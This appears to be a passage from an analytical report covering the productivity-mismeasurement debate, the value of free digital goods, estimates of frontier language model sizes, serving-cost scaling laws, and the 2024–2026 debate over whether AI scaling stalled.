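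The industries that make digital technology were also too small to account for so much missing output. If they produce 8 percent of GDP, official statistics would have to understate their growth by about 19 percentage points a year to miss 1.5 points of growth in the whole economy. Syverson concluded that even if these industries accounted for only a modest share of the missing output, their true growth would have to be several times the official figure.

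Measured national income had been higher than measured output, on average, since 2004. This initially seemed to support the hypothesis, because a company that gives away its product still pays its staff, so their work should appear in income even if the product does not appear in output. But the gap opened before productivity slowed, and it came from unusually high profits, not from wages.

In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) corrected the statistics as far as they could. Byrne had already argued that the official chip index was badly wrong. The three agreed that official indexes missed many improvements in computer hardware and that the errors had grown for some products, but their corrections made the measured slowdown in labor productivity larger.

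The reason was that the United States had been making less of its own hardware. An error in an industry's price index affects measured growth roughly in proportion to the industry's share of domestic output. In a hypothetical case where hardware is 2 percent of output and the index misses 10 points of price decline a year, statistics understate growth by 0.2 points. If the share then falls to 1 percent and the error grows to 15 points, they understate growth by only 0.15 points, even though the index has become less accurate. Correcting the error therefore adds more to growth in the earlier period, which makes the slowdown larger.

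*Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and colleagues, found the same pattern in a problem closely related to matched models. When a product disappears, statisticians often assume that its replacement had the same price change as products that survived. This misses growth if the replacement is a bigger improvement than the assumption implies. The study estimated that US statistics missed about half a percentage point of growth a year from 1983 to 2013, mostly in hotels and restaurants. But the error did not increase much after 2005, so it cannot explain the slowdown.

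An omission from a statistic can therefore explain away a slowdown only if it grew when the slowdown began, by a large enough amount, and in the industries or countries where growth slowed. For microprocessors, economists identified a change in Intel's pricing that made the price index less accurate just as the index's decline slowed, though this probably accounts for only part of the change. For productivity, nobody has found an error that grew by nearly enough to explain the slowdown.

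### What free digital goods are worth

Economists who study free goods reply that GDP is the wrong measure of how much technology helps people. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up various services for a year. The median was $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email and $322 for social media. Most of these choices were hypothetical. In a separate experiment, some participants had to give up Facebook for a month to receive the payment, and they wanted about $40 to $50.

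The figure for search engines alone, multiplied by the number of American adults, would exceed Syverson's $3 trillion. But that total is the value of having search engines at all, and Google was already popular in 2004. Only the gain since then could offset slower growth after that date. People also enjoyed free goods before the internet, including radio and broadcast television, so a fair comparison has to include the growth of unmeasured benefits in earlier decades.

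Studies that estimate growth get much smaller numbers:

- Facebook opened in 2004, so all of its value is new. *GDP-B* (2019), by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, estimated that including it would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to a broader measure of US growth.
- Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2017), in *Measuring the "Free" Digital Economy within the GDP and Productivity Accounts*, valued free content by what companies spent to provide it. Counting this content raised growth by 0.11 points a year from 2005 to 2015, but also by 0.07 points in the previous decade, so it offset only about 0.04 points of the slowdown.
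- Byrne and Corrado (2019), in *Accounting for Innovations in Consumer Digital Services*, measured how much more households got from their devices and internet connections. Their corrections reduced the slowdown in GDP growth after 2007 by nearly 0.3 points a year.

The last estimate is the most favorable to the mismeasurement hypothesis, but 0.3 points is about a fifth of the 1.5-point fall in productivity growth that Syverson set out to explain, though the periods and measures differ. *The Digital Welfare of Nations* (2023), by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, estimated the total value of ten popular digital goods to consumers in 13 countries at about 6 percent of GDP. That is well below the shortfall Syverson calculated, about 17 percent of US GDP, and some of the ten goods were already in use before the slowdown.

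Such surveys may also overstate what some free services contribute. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found that American college students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks if their peers stayed on it. But they would pay an average of $28 to have everyone, themselves included, leave. A survey that asks each person separately would therefore value TikTok at $59 per student, even though the students would, on average, prefer that none of them used it.

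## AI model size and the cost of serving users

AI developers used to publish their models' parameter counts, which looked like a measure of quality. OpenAI's models grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 (2018) to 175 billion in GPT-3 (2020), a factor of about 1,500 in two years. GPT-4, released in March 2023, reportedly had 1.8 trillion. But in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024), Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the best models of 2024 were about a tenth the size of GPT-4.

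| Model | Year | Parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | Published |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | Published |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | Reported, not disclosed by OpenAI |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | about 400 billion | Epoch estimate |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 200 billion | Epoch estimate |

By these figures, OpenAI's main model shrank by almost 90% in little more than a year, but the models did not get worse. By late 2024, even Meta's Llama 3.3, with a published size of 70 billion parameters, scored better than the original GPT-4 across a range of benchmarks.

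### How Epoch estimated the size of GPT-4o

A model produces its answer one token at a time, and for each token the hardware reads the model's parameters from memory and does arithmetic with them. Smaller models are therefore faster and cheaper to run. Models' speeds and prices are public, and Erdil compared them in December 2024.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Output tokens per second |
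|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | at most about 55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | about 60 |
| GPT-4o | $10 | 100 to 150 |

Erdil then used an Epoch model of serving costs to calculate how fast, and at what price, a company could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it on Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 per chip-hour. OpenAI would have needed a model much smaller than GPT-4 to serve it comfortably at over 100 tokens a second. The best match depended on OpenAI's markup, but was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or roughly 200 billion parameters. Erdil warned that this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, giving a range of 100 to 400 billion.

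Speed also doesn't reliably indicate a model's size. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (Bian, Yan and Venkataraman, 2025) found that response times can differ by up to 3.5 times between models with the same number of parameters, because a model with many thin layers runs more slowly than one with a few wide layers. In the paper's tests, a 1-billion-parameter model was slower than one with 14 billion.

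Two later studies estimated size from what models have memorized, a method that doesn't depend on prices or hardware. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, asked models for the next word in passages from 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*. Larger models memorize more of these texts. He calibrated the test on 19 models of known size and concluded that GPT-4o had at least 111 billion parameters.

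*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from its score on 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Among 93 models of known size, scores rose about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. GPT-4o scored 65.4 percent, which corresponds to roughly 390 billion parameters. The method's 90 percent range extends about threefold in each direction, so this estimate is compatible with Epoch's 200 billion. But GPT-4 scored only 68.6 percent, which corresponds to about 620 billion. Both methods suggest that GPT-4o was smaller than GPT-4, but the size of the drop is much less certain than the table of parameter counts implies.

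### Altman's comparison with the gigahertz race

In April 2023, a month after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said at an MIT event that there had been "way too much focus on parameter count". According to VentureBeat, he compared it to the gigahertz race in chips, when "everybody was trying to point to a big number". He also said that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways. The aim was to deliver "the most capable and useful and safe models", as quoted in Landymore's *Bigger, Not Always Better*.

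Altman had an interest in playing down model size. OpenAI had published the size of its earlier models but had just withheld GPT-4's, as The Decoder's *Large language models* pointed out. The company also had to pay for the computers. VentureBeat suspected that the expense of training and running large models was the real reason for the move away from them, although Altman did not say so. Aidan Gomez, who ran the rival developer Cohere, thought the reason was technical: developers had learned over the previous year that they had made models larger than necessary.

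Altman acknowledged that parameter counts might keep rising. Headlines were less precise, including Meyer's (2023) "OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over". VentureBeat came closest to claiming stagnation, writing that the benefits of scale had "leveled off" and that the era of unlimited data, computing and model size was ending, but it expected progress to continue through better designs and more efficient use of data.

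Comparing model size to clock rate works fairly well for 2023 and 2024. A processor's speed depends on work per cycle as well as cycles per second, and a language model's quality depends on its training data as well as its size. In both cases, producers found they could gain more by improving the neglected factor. But Intel stopped pursuing higher clock rates because further increases would have used too much power, while no comparable limit kept developers from building larger models.

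### Why serving costs favor smaller models

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a scaling law named after their model Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms are the extra loss from too few parameters and too little data, so a developer can make up for a smaller N with a larger D. The published coefficients are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

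The Chinchilla researchers looked for the best model that a given amount of training compute could produce. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the cost of serving users. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and serving takes about 2, so the compute over a model's lifetime is

C = 6 · N · D + 2 · N · S

where S is the number of tokens the model processes for users, including the text they send. The developer chooses N and D to minimize C while keeping the loss at a target level. If S is zero, this gives the Chinchilla answer. As S grows, the cheapest model gets smaller, because every served token costs less with a smaller N.

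For example, if a developer wants a loss of 1.93, the model that reaches it with the least training compute has about 32.5 billion parameters. The table compares this model with one half its size that reaches the same loss.

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 32.5 billion | 16.25 billion |
| Loss from limited size, A/N^α | 0.108 | 0.137 |
| Loss from limited data, B/D^β | 0.132 | 0.103 |
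| Training tokens, D | 3.02 trillion | 7.29 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.88 × 10²³ | 7.11 × 10²³ |
| Compute per served token (FLOP) | 65 billion | 32.5 billion |

The smaller model needs 2.4 times as much data as the larger one and 21 percent more training compute, an extra 1.22 × 10²³ operations. It uses 32.5 billion fewer operations for each token served, so the savings offset the extra training compute after about 3.8 trillion tokens. A service that handled 10 billion tokens a day would reach that total in about a year. The smaller model would have used 16 percent less compute in total after 10 trillion served tokens, and 34 percent less after 30 trillion.

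More training data can make up for a smaller model only up to a point. Halving the model again, to about 8 billion parameters, would require 35 trillion training tokens and 2.9 times the original training compute. Below about 3 billion parameters, the formula predicts that no amount of data would reach the target, because the loss from limited size alone would be too high.

In a similar example from Sardana and colleagues, a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model trained Chinchilla-style and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens. The best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data. The researchers estimate that this saves 28 percent of the compute, although the published coefficients give about 17 percent for those sizes.

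Counting operations understates how much money small models save. Hardware typically runs at 40 to 60 percent of its theoretical speed during training, but this can drop to about 1 percent when a model writes its answers, because the model produces tokens one at a time and the chips spend most of their time reading memory. Sardana and colleagues assumed 50 percent for training and for reading users' requests, and 1 percent for writing answers. Under these assumptions, an output token costs 50 times as much as the formula implies. With their average request of 70 input tokens and 215 output tokens, and the same hardware for training and serving, the break-even point in the example falls from 3.8 trillion tokens to about 100 billion. Providers that answer many users at once use their hardware more efficiently than this, so the true break-even point is probably between these two figures.

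### Tests of overtraining

The formula is only useful if small models keep improving when developers train them on far more data than usual. The Chinchilla researchers had mostly tested up to about 100 training tokens per parameter, while the smaller model in the example needs about 450. To test higher ratios, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. They trained the smallest on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and most of the others on no more than 1,000.

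Loss kept falling in every case as training data increased, with no sign of a plateau. Average scores on a broad set of tests covering knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension also improved. But the extra data helped less than formulas fitted to ordinary training runs would predict.

The worked example changes a great deal with the coefficients that Sardana and colleagues fitted to all their own runs. A model half the size of the 32.5-billion-parameter one would need about 27 trillion training tokens instead of 7.3 trillion, and it would break even only after serving about 62 trillion tokens. Those coefficients come from much smaller models, so they may be no more accurate at this size. The direction of the argument is well supported, but a developer could not rely on either break-even figure. Bian and colleagues also object that the method requires developers to forecast a model's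 lifetime use before training it.

In April 2026, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, extended the argument to models that try a problem several times. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A smaller model has a lower p, but the same computing budget allows more attempts. The researchers fixed one budget for training (6ND) and another for answering (2Nk), then looked for the combination of N, D and k that performed best. They used 106 versions of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, including 21 they had deliberately overtrained. The table shows some of the results for models with the same two budgets. A problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

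| Task | Best overtrained model | Best Chinchilla-style model |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 49.9% (37 million parameters) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |

On LAMBADA, the 37-million-parameter model had about 115 billion training tokens and 27 attempts per question, while the 455-million-parameter model had about 9 billion tokens and two attempts. The overtrained models performed better on all eight tasks in the study, and still did so after further training on three of them. The further training made the best model size slightly larger, which fits earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

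The results may not carry over to commercial models, which are more than a hundred times larger, and several of the scores are too close to zero to mean much in practice. The scoring rule also favors small models, because a user who receives 27 answers still has to identify the right one. That is easy for a program that can be tested but much harder for legal advice.

### Distillation and other reasons for smaller models

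Developers also shrink models by *distillation*, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. In the simplest version, the small model learns from high-quality examples that the large one generates. A developer with access to the large model's internals can also train the small one to match the probabilities that the large one assigns to every possible next token. This teaches the small model which alternatives were nearly right as well as which token was correct.

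Erdil thought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled from larger models, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had confirmed this. If he was right, the largest model a company has trained may be bigger than any it sells, and observers who follow only released models will underestimate the frontier.

Demand for AI services rose sharply after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Erdil considered this a major reason for the shift to smaller models. Meta's published figures show, for example, that it trained the Llama 2 family on 2 trillion tokens and the Llama 3 family on 15 trillion, though both included a 70-billion-parameter model. At that size, training compute rose about sevenfold with no change in parameter count, the headline metric. Reasoning models strengthened the incentive to keep models small, since a model that writes ten hidden tokens for every one the user sees needs to write them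 quickly and cheaply.

Models would have shrunk somewhat even without the cost of serving users. An influential 2020 paper, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models," recommended training very large models on relatively little data. The Chinchilla paper later found that this wasted training compute, and its 70-billion-parameter model outperformed the larger GPT-3. That part of the shrinkage came from a correction to training methods, which improved the trade-off between capability and cost. The rest came from developers redirecting effort toward lower serving costs, much as Boeing did when it chose a slower, cheaper airliner.

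### What OpenAI said about its priorities

Altman's remarks around the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 are some of the most direct evidence of what an AI producer optimizes. He told reporters that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but could not offer them because "we don't have the capacity" (Fortune, 2025). He also said that most of what OpenAI was building was for inference, and that the company would be very profitable if it did not have to pay for training (Willison, 2025). Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025) reported that a growing share of OpenAI's capacity was going to answering queries instead of training new models.

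OpenAI also had to decide whom to serve first. According to The Stack, Altman said the company would first give paying ChatGPT users more usage than they had before GPT-5, then meet demand from software developers up to the capacity it had already promised them.

These statements fit the lifetime-cost formula, under which a company short of serving capacity has good reason to release a smaller model than the best one it can train. But they are not neutral evidence, because Altman was seeking enormous sums for data centers, and the claim that OpenAI had better models it lacked the capacity to offer helped his case. Nobody outside the company could check how much better those models were, or whether they were larger.

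### The return of larger models

By late 2026, the largest models had very probably grown again. The strongest evidence comes from developers that publish their models' sizes. In late 2024, Erdil cited Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, as an example of the largest openly available frontier models. Li's 2026 study includes Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, with 1 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion.

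These parameter counts are not directly comparable, though. Llama 3.1 is a *dense* model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many newer models are *mixtures of experts*, which send each token through only a small part of the network. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token. It does about a quarter as much arithmetic per token as a dense 70-billion-parameter model, but needs far more memory. N in the lifetime-cost formula should be the number of parameters used per token, so developers can increase the widely reported total without increasing serving costs proportionally.

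For the leading closed models, only estimates are available.

| Model | Li's estimate | Li's 90% range | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 0.7–6.9 trillion | 111 billion |
| GPT-5 | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 0.3–3.4 trillion | 111 billion |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion | 0.5–5.1 trillion | 433 billion |
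| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion | – |

Nikolić's figures are minimums, so they do not contradict Li's much larger numbers, but they offer little support for them either. For 16 mixture-of-experts models of known size, his minimums ranged from 11 to 86 percent of the true parameter count. Li's method fails when a model declines to answer. It puts Claude Opus 4.8 at 236 billion parameters, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals rather than a smaller model.

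Prices also hint at a model's size and serving cost. Anthropic charged organizations with access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model in early 2026, $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. LLM Stats, a website that collects model data, described Mythos Preview as larger than any previous Claude model. A leaked Anthropic draft called it "very expensive for us to serve", according to a blog post by WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models.

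Mythos Preview cost five times as much as Opus 4.6, but it was not necessarily five times as large. The gap partly reflects a price cut for Opus, since Anthropic had earlier charged $15 and $75 for Opus 4.1. Mythos Preview was also scarce and available only to a small group of customers. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, cost $10 and $50, and the *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists a starting price of $8 and $40. Prices fell by two-thirds from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2, and outsiders cannot tell how much of that came from better hardware, a lower margin or a smaller model. Anthropic has not disclosed the parameter count or architecture of Mythos 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*.

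### How Erdil's forecasts fared

In December 2024, Erdil expected models to stop shrinking. He gave about an 80 percent chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4, and thought that generation would probably arrive in the first half of 2025. GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Li's central estimates for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 are all above 1.8 trillion parameters, but the estimate for Claude Opus 4.1 is only 847 billion, and all four ranges include GPT-4's reported size. Comparing models' scores on the same test is more informative. GPT-5 without extended reasoning scored 7 points higher than GPT-4, which corresponds to nearly three times as many parameters. Erdil was probably right about GPT-5, but there is not enough published evidence to tell whether he was right about the generation as a whole.

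Erdil also gave a 60 percent chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation's release, a period that runs into 2028. Li's estimates imply that GPT-5.5 is a little over twice the size of GPT-5, so growth is within the forecast so far.

His reasons for expecting larger models still look sound. The switch to the Chinchilla recipe could happen only once, and demand was unlikely to jump again as suddenly as it had after GPT-4. Better hardware also makes large models cheaper to serve. He expected a larger model to gain more from a big inference budget, because a small one may become incoherent over a long task. Roberts and colleagues found the opposite when models made many separate attempts at short problems, so the best size probably depends on the kind of work.

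The Chinchilla formula is consistent with Erdil's view. In the earlier example, no model below about 3 billion parameters could reach the target loss. Cutting the reducible part of the loss by another fifth would nearly double that minimum, to about 6 billion. Overtraining lets developers reach a given quality with a smaller model, but they also keep raising the quality they aim for.

Li's results suggest that knowledge of obscure facts is especially hard to fit into a small model. The model size needed for a given score on reasoning benchmarks has been halving about every three and a half months, according to work that Li cites. If the same were true of factual recall, scores on Li's questions would have risen by about 1.3 points a month for models of a fixed size. Across 100 open models released from 2023 to 2026, they rose by about 0.1 points, which Li could not distinguish from zero.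 So a developer who wants a model to remember more still needs more parameters, though a model with web access can look up many of these facts.

The size of future models will depend partly on what customers will pay. Erdil calculated that a 100-trillion-parameter version of GPT-4 could run on 2024 hardware at 10 to 20 tokens a second, for about $3,000 per million output tokens, 24 times the price of Mythos Preview. He guessed that most customers would instead choose models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters and let them reason for longer.

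## Claims since 2024 that AI scaling has hit a wall

After releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI released only smaller models for almost two years. In November 2024, three news organizations suggested that this was because larger models were no longer improving as much as developers had hoped. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some employees doubted it was reliably better at coding. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left that May, as saying that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Bloomberg reported that Google and Anthropic were also disappointed with large models they were developing.

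Most of the sources apart from Sutskever were anonymous, and the reports included no measurements that readers could check. In December Sutskever said at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, that pre-training as the field knew it would end, because computers keep getting faster but there is only one internet to learn from. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, took the reports as confirmation of what he had been saying for years. He had published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 was released.

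Altman replied on X that "there is no wall", but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in December that the easy gains were gone and progress would get harder. OpenAI had a financial interest in the answer, since it had raised $6.6 billion in October from investors who expected its models to keep improving. Sutskever had an interest too, because his new company, Safe Superintelligence, was asking investors to back a different approach. But unlike Marcus, he had seen OpenAI's internal results until he left.

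### From GPT-4.5 to the AI100 report

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025. The launch video drew attention to how little it improved on GPT-4o, and it did worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost a fiftieth as much, according to the blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. About six weeks later OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 to be worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which he called "a big disaster" from the company's point of view, in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

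GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Marcus called it overhyped, and Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, asked in the New Yorker whether AI might not get much better than it already was. Sara Hooker, who had led research at Cohere, argued more broadly in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relationship between training compute and performance had become uncertain, and pointed to small recent models that beat much larger old ones. Such comparisons show that training methods have improved, but a larger model trained with the newer methods might still be better. Hooker, too, had a stake in the question, having co-founded Adaption Labs, a start-up betting against ever-larger training runs.

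She later sat on the 12-person panel behind the third report of AI100, a Stanford project that assesses the state of AI every five years. The report, published on November 10, 2026, credits scaling with the main advances since 2021 but finds that the approach is now "running into data and compute constraints", according to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026). *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) reports, under a headline about scaling "running out of road", that the panel expects progress to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

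That claim is about one method. The same panel called the pace of AI development over the past five years unprecedented and said the next five could be just as surprising if that pace continued. It also warned that the report would be out of date by the time people read it. Twelve days later, OpenAI published the first detailed record of its pre-training progress.

### Four claims that commentators ran together

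People who say that scaling has hit a wall may mean different things, and evidence for one claim often doesn't support another. In the table, a *base model* is a model that has been pre-trained but not yet post-trained.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Who had the evidence in 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The scaling law broke, so loss fell less than the formula predicts | Losses of base models trained with different amounts of compute | Developers |
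| Training compute stopped growing | Compute used in each final training run | Developers, though outsiders could estimate it |
| Each tenfold increase in compute bought less of practical use | Models that differ only in compute, and a measure of usefulness | Developers, and outsiders for a few open models |
| New releases felt like smaller steps | Experience with the products | Anyone |

Most critics outside the companies could observe only how much better each new model felt, which depends on how recently the previous one came out as well as on progress. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, OpenAI released several improved versions of GPT-4, then GPT-4o and its first reasoning models. Someone who had used them all would have compared GPT-4.5 with the most recent one, so even a large total improvement since 2023 would have felt modest.

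Smaller gains also don't imply a broken scaling law, because the law itself predicts them. Under the Chinchilla formula, a developer who multiplies training compute by ten, and divides it in the best way between model size and data, multiplies the reducible part of the loss by

10^(−αβ/(α + β)) = 0.70

where α and β are 0.34 and 0.28. The irreducible part, 1.69, stays the same. The next table starts from the 32.5-billion-parameter model in the earlier example and applies this factor three times.

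| Training compute (FLOP) | Lowest loss | Fall from previous row | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.93 | – | 3 trillion |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.86 | 0.07 | 11 trillion |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 0.05 | 38 trillion |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.77 | 0.04 | 133 trillion |

Each row represents ten times as much compute as the one before and a smaller reduction in loss, even though the formula holds exactly throughout. Two researchers at the same company could therefore give different but truthful accounts, one telling a reporter that the latest run had brought a smaller gain and the other saying that the scaling law still held.

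The practical benefit of a given fall in loss is also unclear. A model must predict many kinds of patterns to reach a very low loss, but nobody knew in advance what loss it would need before it could, say, do original research in neuroscience. Another drop of 0.04 might make a negligible difference or a very large one.

The claim about training compute was roughly right for the best models, at least for a while. Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The compute used in the largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year over the same period, but those runs often didn't produce the best models.

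### Where OpenAI put its compute instead

Each full generation of GPT before GPT-5 used about 100 times as much training compute as the last, but GPT-5 probably used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to a shift from pre-training to post-training. This is the same kind of redirected effort that this report describes for cars and airliners.

Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Then researchers found techniques for training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These techniques made extra post-training improve performance far more than it had before. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, a developer using them could match the old performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute.

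| | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning techniques | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Same performance with them | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

The marginal costs differ even more. Epoch AI thinks tripling post-training had become at least as useful as tripling pre-training. Starting from the first row, tripling post-training costs an extra $4 million, while tripling pre-training costs an extra $400 million. A company facing those costs would choose post-training even if pre-training worked as well as it ever had.

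OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5. But large models take longer to run through the exercises used in reinforcement learning, and the techniques still needed a lot of experimentation and new training data. A smaller model was quicker to finish at a time when Anthropic was beating OpenAI at coding and customers had been expecting something called GPT-5 since late 2023. It was also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

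Chips were scarce as well. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The newer H100 is about three times as fast, so a run 100 times as large would need more than 800,000 H100s (25,000 × 100/3) for the same length of time. Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the lower end of what the old trend implied for GPT-5, would have occupied about half of them for three months, while the company also needed chips for experiments and answering users.

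Outsiders inferred all of this, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. The dollar figures are illustrative and probably too low for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million and expects GPT-4.5 to have cost only slightly less. The estimate of a tenfold saving is based on limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also reports a tenfold saving on three tests, but all three are in science or mathematics, where answers are easy to mark. The saving may well be smaller for writing or giving advice.

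The comparison also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5. If a company uses a large model to write training data for a small one, it is also debatable whether the large model's training should count toward the small model's compute.

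Epoch AI did not expect the shift to post-training to last. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, spending of $2 million would reach $200 million in eight months, and post-training would lose its price advantage. Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would use much more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, similarly wrote that pre-training was not dead but "waiting for reasoning to catch up".

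### GPT-4.5 and the Llama 3 trend

If the pause happened because companies redirected their effort, a company that did spend more on pre-training should have gained from it. GPT-4.5 is the obvious test, and tmychow tried to work out how good it should have been.

He first estimated GPT-4's training compute in three ways. Leaked figures of 280 billion parameters used per token and 13 trillion training tokens give 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The reported number of chips, running for 90 days at a third of their theoretical speed, gives 2.0 × 10²⁵. Multiplying GPT-3's compute by 100 gives 3 × 10²⁵. He settled on 2.5 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and ten times that for GPT-4.5.

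He based the trend on eight text-only Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so he assumed that its training methods had changed little and that differences in the models' scores mostly reflected compute. He fitted a curve of benchmark performance against pre-training compute and extended it to GPT-4.5, whose scores were on or above the curve.

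This is useful evidence that scaling had not suddenly stopped working, but it is weaker than it looks. The largest Llama 3 model used about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the curve has to extend to almost seven times that compute. The comparison is also between two companies with different data and methods.

A more basic problem, raised in a reader's comment on the post, is that post-training became more effective between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and perhaps more focused on the benchmarks people cite. Some of GPT-4.5's score may therefore come from better post-training, which would make pre-training look more productive than it was. Only someone with access to the base models could separate the effects of pre-training and post-training.

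Staying on the trend also doesn't mean that the gain was worth the price. On the Llama 3 curve, ten times the compute might already have produced little improvement that customers would pay for. tmychow's result is evidence about whether returns fell suddenly, while OpenAI's decision to withdraw the model is evidence about whether they were high enough.

### The case that returns had fallen

Some critics accept that the scaling laws hold but still think pre-training stalled. They say the yearly increase in compute used for leading models dropped from more than tenfold to less than threefold, and that each tenfold increase brought fewer practical benefits than people in the industry had expected. Scaling here means adding chips, so a better way to train with the same number of chips would be progress but would not support the argument for adding more.

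The companies' behavior supports this version fairly well. OpenAI built a model with about ten times the compute of GPT-4 and dropped it within months. Grok 4 reportedly used more pre-training data than any earlier model but was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force" a result. That leaves open whether larger runs had stopped being worthwhile or xAI was behind on training methods.

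Supporters of scaling often reply that large models were good but too expensive to serve. Critics can fairly answer that this cost is one reason pre-training stalled, so it isn't evidence against a stall. Intel's cancelled 4 GHz chip was probably feasible too, but clock rates still stalled.

The redirected effort therefore has two possible explanations. Returns to pre-training may have stayed on trend while post-training became better value, or they may have fallen and pushed companies to look for improvements elsewhere. Epoch AI's prices show that the first explanation is enough to account for what OpenAI did, but they don't rule out the second. Post-training could easily have become better value while returns to pre-training were falling.

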